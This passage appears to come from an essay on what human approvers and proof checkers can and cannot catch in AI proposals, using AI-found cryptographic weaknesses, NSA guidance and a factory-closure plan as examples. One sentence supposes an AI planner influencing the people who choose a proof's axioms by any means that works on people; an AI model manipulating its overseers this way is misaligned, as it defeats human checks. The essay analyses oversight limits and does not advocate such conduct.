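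Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), which breaks codes and protects government communications, had cited the companies' discoveries when it urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. It told them to list every use of vulnerable cryptography and to start with hardware that is hard to update. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that a separate joint statement described no "immediate and widespread threat". But Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

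Investors were interested before there was anything to read. In *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), a comic dialogue posted on 27 November, a financial newsletter interrupts Aaronson's Thanksgiving to ask whether the AI companies have broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. After the announcement, the news site Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to protect its owners' coins. The public did not know which algorithms were involved, so anyone who sold because of the announcement knew little more than that weaknesses existed.

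### Effects that a perfect approver would not prevent

Some of an AI's effects depend on an approver's mistakes, as when wording, a false fact or fatigue leads someone to accept what they should have refused. Other effects come from the content itself, because people who learn something true can do things they could not do before.

An approver who never made mistakes would have noticed the wrong debt in Conrad's file and refused the command that deleted a home directory, preventing both harms. But the same approver would confirm that the cryptographic weaknesses were real, and anyone who learned the details could still use them.

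Refusal also works differently in the two cases. A developer who refuses a command to delete a folder still has the folder. Someone who has read how to break a cipher can choose not to publish the method, but will still know it. A checking program helps a little, because it can confirm an answer before any person reads it. Yet an attacker may be able to learn where to look from the proved statement alone, without seeing the proof. Even an oracle limited to "yes" or "no" answers could reveal that a particular algorithm is breakable.

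An announcement also reaches more than one kind of hearer. In Austin's terms, the joint statement was a warning, and one of its perlocutionary effects was to prompt defenders to act. Attackers learned from the same sentences that there was something to find. Withholding the names and methods was an attempt to alert defenders while helping attackers as little as possible. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The difference between the July and December results was what a reader could do with them, which no proof checker measures.

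The AI's discovery of these weaknesses can have consequences even though they had always been there and someone else might have found them, because it matters when people learn of a weakness. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can, and moving to better cryptography in 2027 will not protect a message that someone recorded in 2025. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early.

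### Which proposals a program can check

A program can check a proposal if people can state exactly what would make it right and if that statement covers everything they care about. Theorems and some attacks on cryptography fit this description well. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtle gain in speed. A Lean proof could help, but experts would have to check the wording of the theorem.

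A proof can often cover only part of what matters in an everyday proposal. Given an accurate description of the computer, a program could prove that `rm -r old_site` deletes nothing outside that folder, but it could not prove that nobody needs the files.

Suppose a company plans to close its northern factory in order to return to profit within two years. To prove as a theorem that the plan will work, someone would have to write down, as axioms, how customers, rivals, workers and courts will behave. Lean checks whether the conclusion follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms are true. If one axiom is that customers will accept a price rise, and they don't, a plan with a flawless proof could bankrupt the company. A planner that cannot influence the kernel could still influence the people who choose the axioms, by any means that works on people.

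For a country, even the goal is hard to write down. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib in a Lean version that Buzzard mentions. Yet mathematicians agree on what every term in the conjecture means, while citizens disagree about what "fair" or "prosperous" means. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities even in ordinary mathematical prose. Their result concerns the problem in general, so experts may still translate a particular theorem correctly, but a government's aims are much vaguer than a theorem.

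This is also why length matters much more for plans than for proofs. People can rely on the Riemann proof without reading its 17 million lines of Lean, because the kernel has checked them and people need only understand the statement. A plan too complicated to inspect has no short statement that captures everything people want from it. A program could confirm that the factory plan never spends more cash than the company's forecast provides, but someone would still have to judge the forecast.
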